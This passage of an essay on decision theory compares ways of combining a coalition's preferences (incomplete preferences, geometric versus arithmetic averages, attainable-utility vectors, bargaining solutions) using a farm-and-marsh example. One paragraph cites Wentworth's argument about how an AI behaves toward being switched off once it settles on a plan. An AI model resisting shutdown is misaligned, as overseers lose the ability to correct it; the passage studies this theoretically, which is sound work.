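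Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives formal support to Thornley's side. He proposes a rule called *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, under which the agent picks any currently acceptable plan that was not worse than another acceptable one from an earlier point of view. He proves that an agent who follows this rule never adopts a plan worse than another available one.

The proofs cover different assumptions about choice over time. An agent can pick the plan that looks best at each step and remain free to reconsider. Petersen shows that this works under certainty. It also works under uncertainty if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. An agent that predicts its own later choices and reasons backwards from them doesn't need that condition. An agent that makes a plan and sticks to it avoids the problem by construction, but may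 have to act against its preferences at a later step.

Petersen also argues that repeated use of the rule would not gradually turn incomplete preferences into complete ones if the agent knows which options it will face. An agent that encounters options it had never considered may lose some of its freedom to choose either way, but only up to a limit. Under certain assumptions, if options can be ranked within groups but not between them, the agent can still choose among at least as many options as there are groups. The farm's original four choices form three groups, because only declining and buying the truck can be ranked against each other.

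In the comments on Petersen's post, Wentworth replies that this defines the problem away. Petersen gives the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but the mule could just as well have chosen the water. Wentworth argues that what matters for switching off an AI is how it behaves after choosing a plan, when it acts as if its preferences were complete. Likewise, if the cooperative picks a plan that drains the marsh, it doesn't help the bird member that a plan without drainage was equally permissible at the start.

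Thornley and Petersen also assume a single agent that applies one rule throughout, so no part of it can withdraw when its turn to lose comes. That may be reasonable for the parts of one person, but separate people have to make the rule binding. If the others accepted their losses on the understanding that the meadow's successor would follow, the cattle keeper must be unable to block it. Whichever side is right, a coalition of separate people therefore needs an enforceable agreement. Its members must choose whether to agree on a complete ranking or only to avoid plans that are worse for some members and better for none.

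## How does a geometric average change the verdict?

The farm's arithmetic average is highest when the cooperative drains the whole marsh, while a committee with vetoes would refuse to drain any of it. The geometric average rises with partial drainage but falls with full drainage.

### The geometric expectation

The AI researcher Scott Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, argues for using averages of this kind much more widely. He uses the title phrase for a group of techniques that tend to maximise a *geometric expectation*, which is a geometric average with probabilities as the weights. For positive values x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, it is

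x₁^p₁ × … × xₙ^pₙ = exp(p₁ log x₁ + … + pₙ log xₙ).

One of Garrabrant's examples is Kelly betting, a method for deciding how much to stake on a favourable bet. Suppose a coin toss multiplies the stake by 2.5 on heads and by 0.2 on tails. The average multiplier is 1.35, so a gambler who maximises expected wealth stakes everything on each toss. But after five heads and five tails, this gambler has only about 3 per cent of the original money. A Kelly bettor maximises the geometric expectation of wealth by staking about 29 per cent of it each time, and gains more than 60 per cent over the same ten tosses.

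This long-run argument doesn't carry over to a coalition. A gambler who loses one round can win the money back in the next, but a good harvest doesn't give the bird member any birds. Garrabrant relies mainly on fairness. He imagines choosing from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which member one will be, so the weights are the probabilities of being each member. He takes an ordinary expectation over what might happen to each member and a geometric expectation over who one might be.

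The veil alone doesn't settle which average to use. Someone who treated their own identity like any other uncertainty would maximise the arithmetic average. Choosing the geometric average requires the further judgment that large gains to some members should not easily make up for leaving another with almost nothing. Garrabrant concedes that he doesn't have a complete theory and hasn't explained where the zero points come from.

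### Testing an acquisition

As before, let v be the attainable-utility vector if the coalition declines an acquisition and w the vector if it goes ahead. If all entries are positive, the acquisition raises the weighted geometric average exactly when

p₁ log(w₁/v₁) + … + pₙ log(wₙ/vₙ) > 0.

With equal weights, this means that the product of the ratios wᵢ/vᵢ must be more than 1.

| Choice | Grain ratio | Cattle ratio | Birds ratio | Product |
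|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a truck | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.32 |
| Drain part of the marsh | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.216 |
| Drain all of the marsh | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.72 |

If every weight is positive, an acquisition that ranks above declining in the Pareto order always passes, because none of its ratios has a negative logarithm and at least one has a positive logarithm. An acquisition can also pass when a member loses. Partial drainage, for example, passes even though it leaves a member worse off.

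The weights still matter. If grain and cattle split the remaining weight equally, the two averages favour the following choices.

| Weight on the birds | Highest arithmetic average | Highest geometric average |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.11 | Full drainage | Full drainage |
| 0.11 to 0.31 | Full drainage | Partial drainage |
| 0.31 to 0.43 | Full drainage | Truck |
| 0.43 to 0.50 | Partial drainage | Truck |
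| 0.50 to 1 | Truck | Truck |

With equal weights, the birds have a weight of 0.33, which is barely enough for the truck to beat partial drainage on the geometric average. If the bird member had a tenth of the weight, switching to the geometric average would not protect it, because both averages would favour draining the whole marsh.

### How much the others must gain

Suppose that one of n equally weighted members loses a fraction L of their attainable utility and each of the others gains a fraction g. The acquisition passes if

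(1 + g)ⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − L) > 1.

In a coalition of three, if one member loses half, the other two must each gain more than √2 − 1, or 41.4 per cent, for the geometric average to rise. If all three started with equal entries, the arithmetic average would rise once the other two each gained more than 25 per cent.

The required gain per member falls quickly as the coalition grows. The arithmetic figures below again assume equal starting entries.

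| Members | One loses 50%: geometric | One loses 50%: arithmetic | One loses 99%: geometric | One loses 99%: arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41.4% | 25% | 900% | 49.5% |
| 11 | 7.2% | 5% | 58.5% | 9.9% |
| 101 | 0.70% | 0.50% | 4.7% | 0.99% |

In the coalition of 101, a gain of just over 4.7 per cent for everyone else outweighs a 99 per cent loss for one member. That is almost five times the gain the arithmetic average requires. Even so, the geometric average protects each member of a large coalition only weakly unless the loss is total. In that case 1 − L is zero, and no gain to the others can outweigh the loss.

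A member can also lose almost everything in stages. Suppose a coalition of three makes ten acquisitions, each of which halves the same member's entry and raises the other two by 42 per cent. Each acquisition passes, but after all ten, the first member has less than a thousandth of its original entry and the others have about 33 times theirs. A coalition that wants to guarantee its members a minimum has to set one separately.

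The geometric average also can't compare two situations that each leave someone with nothing, because it is zero for both. If a coalition goes from (0, 10, 10) to (0, 20, 20), the geometric average stays at 0, even though two members' entries doubled and nobody lost anything. The same thing happens in the eight-state environment described earlier, when each of eight members cares about a different state. From either the lower left or the lower right state, four members can't get anything, so both states have a geometric average of zero.

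### Comparing the two averages

A weighted geometric average is never higher than the arithmetic average with the same weights, a result called the *inequality of the means*. If all members start with the same entry, c, both averages start at c, so any change that raises the geometric average also raises the arithmetic one. The geometric test is therefore stricter when the starting entries are equal. For example, the farm starts at (10, 10, 10), and full drainage passes the arithmetic test but fails the geometric one.

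When a coalition's members have unequal entries, an acquisition can raise the geometric average while lowering the arithmetic one. If a coalition of two moves from (1, 25) to (6, 16), the arithmetic average falls from 13 to 11. The geometric average rises from 5 to about 9.8, because the first entry grows sixfold while the second falls by about a third.

For small changes, log(wᵢ/vᵢ) is close to (wᵢ − vᵢ)/vᵢ, so the geometric test nearly matches an arithmetic test in which member i's weight is pᵢ/vᵢ. At (1, 25), a small gain for the first member counts 25 times as much as an equal gain for the second. The geometric average therefore gives priority to members with low entries, and this priority weakens as their entries rise.

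With logarithms, a doubling and a halving cancel out, so the vectors (1, 2) and (2, 1) tie. If we averaged the members' percentage changes instead, a coalition could switch back and forth between the two vectors and count every move as a gain. Going from (1, 2) to (2, 1) is a gain of 100 per cent for one member and a loss of 50 per cent for the other, which is an average gain of 25 per cent, and going back gives the same average.

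A variant of POWER takes a geometric average over a wide distribution of goals. If an agent can settle in the best of n places with independent uniform rewards, POWER is n/(n + 1) and the geometric average is e^(−1/n). Adding a second option raises POWER from 0.50 to 0.67 and the geometric average from 0.37 to 0.61. With ten options, the two are nearly equal, at 0.909 and 0.905. Both measures rank situations by the number of options in this example, but the geometric average falls further below POWER when there are very few options.

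### Changing the unit and moving the zero

Changing one member's unit can reverse the arithmetic ranking but leaves the geometric ranking the same. But the geometric ranking does depend on where each member's zero is. Adding 10 to every entry has the following effect.

| Choice | Original entries | Original geometric average | New entries | New geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline everything | (10, 10, 10) | 10 | (20, 20, 20) | 20 |
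| Buy a truck | (12, 11, 10) | 10.97 | (22, 21, 20) | 20.98 |
| Drain part of the marsh | (19, 16, 4) | 10.67 | (29, 26, 14) | 21.94 |
| Drain all of the marsh | (20, 18, 2) | 8.96 | (30, 28, 12) | 21.60 |

The order from best to worst was truck, partial drainage, declining, full drainage. It is now partial drainage, full drainage, truck, declining, although neither the farm nor what its members want has changed. If we add more than about 26.6 to every entry, the geometric average ranks all four choices exactly as the arithmetic average does. Moving the zero further away makes every loss smaller in proportion, so the extra protection for members who lose gradually disappears.

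Members may therefore argue about zeros instead of units. Moulin, in *Cardinal Welfarism*, compares the incentives to misreport under different ways of combining utilities. A member can gain by exaggerating the scale of their utilities if the coalition maximises the sum, or by understating them if it maximises the lowest utility. Maximising the product removes both incentives, but a member can still gain by claiming a higher zero. On the farm, the bird member could make partial drainage fail the geometric test by raising the zero by only 1.06 units.

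### Where a zero could come from

One candidate is what each member would get if the coalition broke down. Suppose the bird member would then get 3 of the original units, and the other two nothing. After subtracting these amounts, partial drainage cuts the bird member's entry from 7 to 1 and fails. Full drainage cuts it to −1, which has no logarithm. Since attainable utility is the best the coalition could do for a member, a negative entry means that the bird member would be better off leaving, whatever plan the coalition followed afterwards. A voluntary coalition could reasonably rule out such an acquisition.

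An acquisition may also change what members would get in a breakdown, for example if the grower would keep the truck. The coalition then needs the same zero for both vectors, such as the breakdown outcome if it declines the acquisition. Otherwise, an entry could rise just because the member's fallback got worse.

A second candidate for the zero is the worst possible outcome for each member. In most of Moulin's examples with positive utilities, zero is the lowest feasible level. But this choice makes the result depend on outcomes that nobody would choose. If the farm acquired a chemical that could poison the marsh, the worst outcome for the birds would become worse. If this lowered the zero by 10 units, partial drainage would reduce the birds' entry from 20 to 14, a loss of 30 per cent instead of 60, so the new danger would make drainage easier to justify.

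Moulin shows how much can depend on the choice of zero with an example about placing a public facility along a street. Suppose one household lives at one end and another in the middle, and both want a post office nearby. If each household's utility is zero when the post office is a full street length away, the product of their utilities is highest when the office is halfway between them. If each household's utility is instead zero when the office is as far from it as the street allows, the zero for the household in the middle is only half a street away, and the product is highest with the office at that household's door. The total distance is the same in both places, so the arithmetic average of the utilities is too.

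Some goals have a natural zero, such as no wagonloads of grain, but others don't. A member who wants the water in the marsh to be exactly 60 centimetres deep may be as unhappy with a flood as with a drought, so zero depth isn't a natural zero of utility.

It might also be possible to measure welfare on a scale with a fixed zero. We measure length by laying rods end to end and comparing the result with other rods. In *Extensive measurement in social choice*, Nebel studies what would follow for collective decisions if we could measure welfare similarly, by comparing things that can be combined so that their values add. Such measurements give a *ratio scale*, which has a fixed zero but an arbitrary unit, like length in metres or feet.

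### Why ratio scales lead to a geometric average

If members' utilities have a meaningful zero but no common unit, a reasonable ranking of utility vectors should not change when one member changes units. Suppose the ranking also treats members alike, so that (4, 1) ties with (1, 4). Dividing the second member's figures by four turns these vectors into (4, ¼) and (1, 1), so these must tie too. A fourfold gain for one member therefore offsets a fourfold loss for the other. The same argument works for any multiple and any starting point, and the geometric average with equal weights makes the same trade-offs.

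The argument for the arithmetic average is similar. Treating members alike means that (4, 1) ties with (1, 4). If moving one member's zero should never matter, we can subtract 3 from the second member's figures, so (4, −2) must tie with (1, 1). A gain of 3 for one member then offsets a loss of 3 for the other. Moulin reports that, among rankings that treat members alike and respect the Pareto order, only the product is independent of members' separate units, and only the sum is independent of their separate zeros. Endriss (2008), in *Social Welfare Orderings*, derives the first result from the second by taking logarithms, which turn a change of unit into a change of zero.

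This result depends on letting each member's unit change separately. If the ranking only has to stay the same when all units change by the same factor, many other averages are possible. Moulin adds two conditions for continuous rankings of positive utilities. Members whose utilities stay the same should have no influence on the comparison, and moving utility from a better-off member to a worse-off one, without reversing their positions, should not make things worse. This leaves a family of rankings that runs from the sum, through the product, to rankings that come as close as we like to putting the worst-off member first. One ranking in the family minimises the sum of 1/uᵢ. It places partial drainage below doing nothing, because partial drainage raises that sum from 0.30 to 0.37.

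In *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, Weymark and Tsui (1997) drop the requirement to treat members alike. They show that for positive utilities, a continuous ranking that respects the Pareto order and doesn't change when each member's utility is rescaled separately must be a weighted geometric average. The weights are all positive if an outcome must rank higher whenever one member gains and nobody loses. If it must rank higher only when everyone gains, some members may have zero weight.

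The result changes if utilities can be negative. Weymark and Tsui find that the weaker of these Pareto conditions then forces the ranking to follow only one member's utility. With the stronger one, no ranking satisfies all the conditions.

*Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel 2023) gives a simpler proof of the first of these results. Changing the two members' units turns (1, −1,000,000) into (1,000,000, −1) and leaves (0, 0) unchanged. Both vectors must therefore compare with (0, 0) in the same way, although one involves a huge loss and the other a tiny one. So only the signs of the entries can matter in a comparison with (0, 0). Nebel shows that one member's sign must then always decide, and extends this result to comparisons between any two vectors. The geometric average avoids it only because it is restricted to positive entries.

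### Gambles and the independence axiom

The main objection to a geometric average is that it can violate the *independence axiom* of expected utility theory when an acquisition has uncertain results. The axiom requires that if one option is better than another, it stays better when we mix both with the same chance of a third.

Suppose two members with equal weights can either decline a purchase and have (9, 9), or buy and get (16, 4) or (4, 16) with equal probability. Declining has a geometric average of 9 and each possible result of buying has a geometric average of 8, so declining is better than either result. But each member's expected entry after buying is 10, so the geometric average of the expected entries is also 10, and buying ranks above declining. This violates the independence axiom, which implies that if declining is better than both possible results, it is also better than a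 gamble between them.

The coalition could instead take the geometric average of each result and then compare expected logarithms. This satisfies the axiom and makes declining the gamble better. But both members would rather have an expected 10 than a certain 9, so the coalition would overrule a unanimous preference. The arithmetic average avoids this conflict because it is 10 for the gamble and for each of its results.

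The economist John Harsanyi proved in the 1950s that only weighted sums have this advantage. Suppose the coalition and each of its members rank gambles by expected utility. If the coalition is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant. If the coalition also respects its members' unanimous preferences, no weight can be negative, at least when the members' goals can vary independently. A coalition that uses the geometric test has to break one of these conditions. Because each entry in the attainable-utility vector is already an expectation, the test violates the independence axiom of expected utility.

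Garrabrant accepts this and rejects the axiom. In his example, Alice would like to move to Atlanta and her husband Bob would prefer Boston. They also have an 80 per cent chance of moving to California, which is Bob's first choice and about as good as Boston for Alice. The following utilities fit this example, with California worth 1 to Alice and 10 to Bob.

| Plan | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Geometric average |
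|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 1 | 6 | 2.45 |
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 1.73 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 1 | 9.2 | 3.03 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 1.4 | 8.2 | 3.39 |

The couple choose Boston when California is not a possibility. If both options include the same 80 per cent chance of California, they choose Atlanta as the fallback instead, because California already serves Bob's interests so well.

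A critic can try to exploit this. Once California has fallen through, the couple would seem willing to pay to switch from Atlanta to Boston, although they could have chosen Boston as the fallback for free. Garrabrant replies that they wouldn't switch. They chose Atlanta as part of a fair plan, and Bob accepted Atlanta in return for his good prospects in California. They should keep to the plan even after learning that California fell through.

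This reply requires the couple to give weight to possibilities that can no longer happen. Gustafsson raised a similar objection to Thornley's use of past options. The reply also requires Bob to keep his word when he has nothing left to gain, which may be easier for the parts of one agent than for a coalition of strangers.

Compensation could make the sacrifice unnecessary. If Bob could transfer utility to Alice at a fixed rate, the couple could choose the plan with the highest sum at that rate and share the benefits afterwards. Garrabrant agrees that they should do this when such transfers are possible, but he assumes in his example that they aren't, because where to live is too large a decision for an efficient side payment.

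Another way to keep the axiom is to describe outcomes more fully. "Atlanta after losing a good chance of California" and "Atlanta with no such chance" would then be different outcomes, and the couple could value them differently without breaking the axiom. But this makes the axiom much less restrictive, because one could write any concern about fairness into the outcomes after the fact.

A commenter on *Should we maximize the geometric expectation of utility* objects that the choice of values depends on how they will be averaged. Someone writing down values for a robot to act on would first ask how the robot was going to average them, and would write different numbers depending on the answer. The commenter concludes that it is simpler to keep the arithmetic average and adjust the values.

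That works when the numbers are used for nothing else. In a coalition, though, a member's utilities also describe their attitude to risk. A grower whose utility is the number of wagonloads is indifferent between 10 wagonloads for certain and an even chance of 6 or 14. If we replaced the grower's utilities with their logarithms, the grower would appear to prefer the certain 10, so the logarithms would describe a different goal.

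Members may also disagree about how likely different results are. *Belief-weighted Nash Aggregation of Savage Preferences* (Sprumont, 2018) studies rankings based on a weighted product of the members' expected utilities. Each member's expected utility is calculated from that member's own beliefs and has a fixed zero, and the weights can also depend on what the members believe.

### Weights for any efficient division

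The two averages also differ when a coalition can divide something in any proportion. In *Respecting your local preferences*, a post in his sequence, Garrabrant describes an agent who is two-thirds in favour of saving the world and one-third of playing video games. The part that wants to save the world first proposes to take all the time because it is the larger part, but the proposal doesn't last.

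Suppose the agent has 30 free hours a week and each part's utility is the number of hours it gets. The arithmetic average is highest when the larger part gets all 30 hours. The geometric average is highest when the parts get 20 and 10, in proportion to their weights. If the weights shifted from 51 and 49 per cent to 49 and 51, maximizing the arithmetic average would move all 30 hours from one part to the other, while maximizing the geometric average would move about 36 minutes.

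The *geometric utilitarian theorem* extends this to more general choices. Let F be the set of utility lists from which the coalition can choose, and assume that F is closed and bounded and includes every mixture of its members. Suppose u* is a list in F with positive entries, and no other list in F ranks above it in the Pareto order. Then some weights make u* the list in F with the highest geometric average.

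To find these weights, we start with arithmetic ones. Because F includes all mixtures, there are weights a₁, …, aₙ for which u* has the highest arithmetic average in F. The geometric weights are each member's share of that average:

pᵢ = aᵢu*ᵢ / (a₁u*₁ + … + aₙu*ₙ).

For any other list u in F, the inequality of the means gives

Σ pᵢ log(uᵢ/u*ᵢ) ≤ log(Σ pᵢuᵢ/u*ᵢ) = log(Σ aᵢuᵢ / Σ aᵢu*ᵢ) ≤ 0.

The last step holds because u* has the highest arithmetic average. So u's geometric average is no higher than that of u*. For the 30 hours, every division has the same total, so the arithmetic weights are equal and the geometric weights are the parts' shares of the time.

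Any division that wastes nothing and leaves everyone above zero is best for some set of weights, so the theorem doesn't determine which division a coalition should choose. A member who dislikes the result can always find weights that justify another. The geometric average limits the members' choice only if they settle the weights and zero points beforehand.

Anyone using a geometric average also has to decide who counts as a separate party. Suppose four members with equal weights choose between utilities of (2, 2, 2, 5) and (2, 3, 2, 3). The products are 40 and 36, so the first option is better. Now suppose the first two members form one team and the last two another. The teams' products are 4 and 10 under the first option, and 6 and 6 under the second. If each team could reach a product of 3 alone, and the teams multiply only their gains above that level, the first option scores 1 × 7 =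 7 and the second 3 × 3 = 9. Grouping the members into teams with their own zero points reverses the choice, even though the members' utilities are the same.

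## Can the members attain these utilities together?

The comparisons so far have mostly used the attainable-utility vector, in which each entry assumes a different plan. This makes the vector an *ideal point*, a list of the highest utility each member could attain separately. A coalition can follow only one plan, and usually no single plan achieves all of these utilities.

This matters for Ann and Ben's earlier purchase, which raised both their entries even though each of the new options gives one of them nothing. Cleo's utilities were halfway between theirs, so when her entry fell from 3.5 to 2.5, the best average that Ann and Ben could get if they had to choose together fell by the same amount.

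### The best shared plan

Each plan π gives the members a list of utilities, (EU₁(π, s), …, EUₙ(π, s)). The *jointly attainable set* contains the lists for all available plans. Suppose the farm has four plans if it declines every acquisition.

| Plan | Grain | Cattle | Birds | Arithmetic average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat on every field | 10 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.15 |
| Pasture on every field | 0 | 10 | 3 | 4.33 | 0 |
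| Wet meadow on every field | 0 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Some of each | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5.67 | 5.65 |
| Separate bests (no single plan) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The vector credits the farm with an average of 10, but no plan averages more than 5.67. The error is always in this direction. For any plan π, member i's utility EUᵢ(π, s) is at most Vᵢ(s), because Vᵢ(s) is the highest that any plan gives that member. Multiplying these inequalities by the weights and adding them gives

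p₁EU₁(π, s) + … + pₙEUₙ(π, s) ≤ p₁V₁(s) + … + pₙVₙ(s).

Under any shared plan, each member gets at most their separate best, so the best average under one plan never exceeds the average of the separate bests. If no utility is negative, the same is true of the geometric average, because raising both sides of each member's inequality to the power of that member's weight and multiplying the results preserves the inequality. When every weight and every separate best is positive, the two sides are equal only if a single plan is best for every member.

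*Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* (2021), a post from a project that Turner mentored, calls the version for sums the "Alignment Inequality" and uses the gap between the two sides to measure how far the goals of a game's players conflict. For the farm, the gap is 30 − 17 = 13. One far-fetched but hugely beneficial plan can change this measure drastically, as with the winning lottery ticket.

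The vector also doesn't record how well a single plan can do when several members count at once. Let h(p) be the highest weighted average of the members' utilities that any single plan gives when the weights are p. Putting all the weight on member i makes h(p) equal to Vᵢ(s), so the vector records h only at the n weightings where a single member has all the weight.

### One cake, many members

Suppose n members divide one cake, and each member's utility is the fraction they get. Each member's best plan gives them the whole cake, so the vector is (1, 1, …, 1), and its arithmetic and geometric averages are both 1. In any division, the fractions add up to at most 1, so their arithmetic average is at most 1/n. The geometric average can't exceed the arithmetic one, so it is also at most 1/n, which it reaches when everyone gets 1/n of the cake. With ten members, the vector's average is therefore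 ten times the highest average they can attain together.

Now suppose instead that each member has utility 1 if a firework display takes place. The vector is again (1, 1, …, 1), but here one plan gives every member a utility of 1.

The difference matters when a coalition recruits. If a fourth person who also wants the cake joins a coalition of three, the original members' entries stay at 1, even though an equal share of the cake falls from 1/3 to 1/4. A fourth spectator at the fireworks doesn't reduce what the others get.

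### When the two measures move in opposite directions

An acquisition can raise every entry in the vector while worsening the members' joint prospects, or lower every entry while improving them. The vector can therefore rank acquisitions incorrectly. The overstatement would do little harm if it were always by the same factor, because the ranking would still be correct.

Suppose two members can choose among the utility pairs (6, 6), (8, 0) and (0, 8), measured in a common unit. An acquisition would replace these options with one of the sets below.

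| Options | Attainable-utility vector | Best equal result |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 6), (8, 0), (0, 8) | (8, 8) | 6 each |
| (10, 0), (0, 10) | (10, 10) | an expected 5 each, by coin flip |
| (7, 7) | (7, 7) | 7 each |

Replacing the original options with (10, 0) and (0, 10) raises both entries from 8 to 10, because either member would get more if the coalition served that member alone. But the compromise that gave each member a certain 6 is no longer available, and the fairest remaining choice is to flip a coin for the 10, which gives each an expected 5. Replacing the original options with (7, 7) lowers both entries from 8 to 7, yet both members can now get 7 together, up from 6 under the original equal division.

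The best equal-weight average from one plan changes in the same way, from 6 to 5 or from 6 to 7. If the weights are unequal and the heavier one is q, the best shared average is the larger of 6 and 8q from the original options, and 10q from the all-or-nothing pair. Losing the compromise lowers the best shared average only if q is below 0.6. Gaining the (7, 7) option raises it unless q is at least 7/8. When one member has nearly all the weight, the best shared plan is close to that member's own best plan, so the vector's entry for that member is a good guide to the best shared average.

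### Describing everything the members can have together

A coalition can avoid these mistakes by working with the jointly attainable set itself, as *multi-objective* methods do in reinforcement learning. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes decision problems in which the reward is a list of numbers, one for each objective, so the value of a plan is also a list.

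Hayes and colleagues give the example of a lake with a dam. Farmers downstream want the operator to store water through the winter and spring for the irrigation season. People on the shores want the level kept within a range that avoids floods. A full lake helps the farmers but puts the shores at risk, so adding up the best case for each group would require a lake that is both full and safely low. Hayes and colleagues recommend that engineers compute a set of plans that might be best, with each plan's results for every objective, and let the people responsible choose, rather than guess in advance how much weight each objective should get.

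The usual starting point is the *Pareto front*, which contains every plan that no other plan beats in the Pareto order, with objectives in place of members. The front can be very large. A *coverage set* is a subset of the front that still includes a best plan for every utility function the user might have. If that function is a weighted sum, the subset needs only one best plan for each choice of weights, and Hayes and colleagues call it a *convex coverage set*.

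Suppose the two members also had the option (6.5, 3) alongside (6, 6), (8, 0) and (0, 8). It is on the Pareto front, because each of the other three is worse for one of the members, but no weights give it the highest weighted sum. Choosing (6, 6) with probability 3/4 and (8, 0) with probability 1/4 gives an expected (6.5, 4.5), which is better for the second member and no worse for the first. The convex coverage set therefore consists of the original three options, and mixing them at random produces everything else on the frontier.

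This works in general. Hayes and colleagues report that if the coalition may choose at random, a convex coverage set is enough to build a best plan for any utility function that rises with each objective. Tarsney points out that in decision trees with finitely many strategies, mixing makes the set of available lotteries convex and compact. Expected utilities are linear in the probabilities, so the set of jointly attainable utilities is also convex and compact. It contains every point between any two of its points, and it contains its own boundary, so the best points exist.

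Random choice isn't always acceptable. Hayes and colleagues expect that patients would object to a doctor who picked medicines at random. They distinguish cases where a person cares about the average over many occasions, such as a daily commute, from cases where each outcome matters on its own, such as a course of treatment. The coin flip between (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives both members 5 on average, but one of them gets nothing each time. Members who face the choice every week may accept that. If they face it only once, the geometric average of their utilities after the flip is zero whichever way the coin lands.

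### What a coalition can guarantee

The plans in these examples lead to known results or known odds, but what a coalition gets may also depend on people outside it. Game theorists met this problem early. In the classical theory of coalitions, a single number v(S) describes what coalition S can secure, because the members can divide the total among themselves however they like. *Von Neumann-Morgenstern solutions to cooperative games without side payments* (Aumann and Peleg, 1960) extended the theory to coalitions whose members can't compensate one another in this way.

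*The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* (Aumann, 1961) defines v(S) as a set of payoff lists, because one number is not enough to describe what a coalition can achieve without side payments. A list belongs to the set if the coalition can achieve at least the listed payoffs for all its members at once. The set is convex, and two coalitions with no members in common can achieve together whatever each can achieve separately.

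"Can achieve" has two meanings. Peters and Sudhölter (2012), in *Bezalel Peleg*, a survey of Peleg's work, summarise them as what a coalition can attain by itself, called *α-effectiveness*, and what others can't prevent it from attaining, called *β-effectiveness*. Under α-effectiveness, the coalition must have one joint strategy that gives each member at least the listed amount whatever the outsiders do. Under β-effectiveness, it needs only a reply to each strategy the outsiders might use that gives each member at least that amount, and the replies may differ.

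The two differ in the following game, which has the same structure as one of Aumann's examples. Two members jointly choose top or bottom, and an outsider chooses left or right. The pairs are the members' utilities.

| Coalition | Outsider goes left | Outsider goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Bottom | (2, 2) | (1, 3) |

If the coalition cared only about its first member, it could choose top and guarantee that member at least 2. If it cared only about the second, it could choose bottom and guarantee that member 2. The vector of separate guarantees is therefore (2, 2), but the coalition can't guarantee 2 to both. If it might choose top, the second member's expected utility is below 2 when the outsider goes left, and if it might choose bottom, the first member's is below 2 when the outsider goes right. The best equal guarantee is an expected 1.5 each, which the coalition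 achieves by flipping a fair coin between top and bottom.

But if the coalition knows what the outsider will do, it can always get (2, 2) by answering left with bottom and right with top. So the coalition is β-effective for (2, 2) but not α-effective. Aumann thought that β-effectiveness, although less intuitive, might prove more significant because of what happens when people play the same game repeatedly. A group that breaks an agreement for a quick gain must then sustain that gain while everyone else retaliates. He shows that the agreements that survive endless repetition are those that no group can, in the β sense, improve on for all its members.

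### Choosing one point from the set

An acquisition that keeps every old plan also keeps every list in the jointly attainable set. But the members still have to pick one list, and if the set grows, they may pick one that is worse for someone.

*Bargaining solutions* are rules for making this choice. They start from the zero point, the list of utilities that the members get if they fail to agree. The *Nash solution*, which John Nash proposed in 1950, picks the list with the greatest product of gains over the zero point. This again uses an equal-weight geometric average, but applies it to lists that the members can attain together instead of to the ideal point.

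Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different rule for two people from four axioms. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* gives both people the same fraction of their greatest possible gain, and makes that fraction as large as the set allows. The ideal point, here the attainable-utility vector, therefore sets the proportions. The economist Shiran Rachmilevitch describes a third rule, the *egalitarian solution*, as the point where the Pareto frontier meets the line of equal payoffs. It is the "best equal result" of the earlier example and, unlike the other two rules, requires utilities to be measured in a common unit.

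Suppose the two members get (0, 0) if they fail to agree, and they can mix options at random. The rules then give these results.

| Options | Ideal point | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 6), (8, 0), (0, 8) | (8, 8) | (6, 6) | (6, 6) | (6, 6) |
| The same, plus (8, 5.6) | (8, 8) | (8, 5.6) | (6.15, 6.15) | (6.15, 6.15) |
| The same, plus (16, 0) | (16, 8) | (8, 4.8) | (8.73, 4.36) | (6, 6) |
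| Only (6, 6) and (0, 8) | (6, 8) | (6, 6) | (4.8, 6.4) | (6, 6) |

Adding (8, 5.6) removes no option and lowers neither entry of the vector. For any utility the first member gets, the most the second could get alongside it is at least as high as before. Yet the second member's utility falls from 6 to 5.6 under the Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the two utilities, because that product rises from 36 to 44.8. Kalai and Smorodinsky had noticed that this could happen, according to *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity*. Under their own rule, both members gain. The rule picks the farthest point in the set on the line from the zero point to the ideal point, so enlarging the set without moving the ideal point can't lower either member's utility.

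That protection no longer holds if the ideal point moves. Adding (16, 0) doubles the first member's entry and leaves the second member's at 8, so the acquisition passes the Pareto test. But the first member can now claim a larger share of a compromise, and the second member's utility falls from 6 to 4.36 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and to 4.8 under the Nash solution. Only the egalitarian solution leaves it at 6. A member who expects the coalition to use the Kalai–Smorodinsky or Nash solution therefore has reason to oppose an acquisition that lowers nobody's entry.

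The last row shows a difference in principle between the two bargaining rules. Removing (8, 0) leaves the agreement (6, 6) available, and the Nash solution still selects it, as the axiom of *independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires. *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* describes the axiom as applying when some options disappear "but the chosen agreement of this problem remains feasible". The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to (4.8, 6.4), which gives each member 80 per cent of their utility at the new ideal point.

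A defender of Nash's axiom can say that (8, 0) was never going to be the agreement, so losing it should change nothing. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) reports the long-standing criticism that the axiom ignores shifts in bargaining power when the set of options shrinks. Here, the first member can no longer point to a possible 8. On the other hand, the members can end up at the zero point if talks fail, whereas the ideal point is usually impossible, and it isn't obvious why an impossible outcome should strengthen anybody's claim. For a coalition, the dispute is about how to use the attainable-utility vector. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule uses it to set the size of each member's claim, even though it doesn't describe what they will receive.

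### When the separate vector is the right measure

There are coalitions for which each entry does describe something that a member can expect to have, or a fixed share of it.

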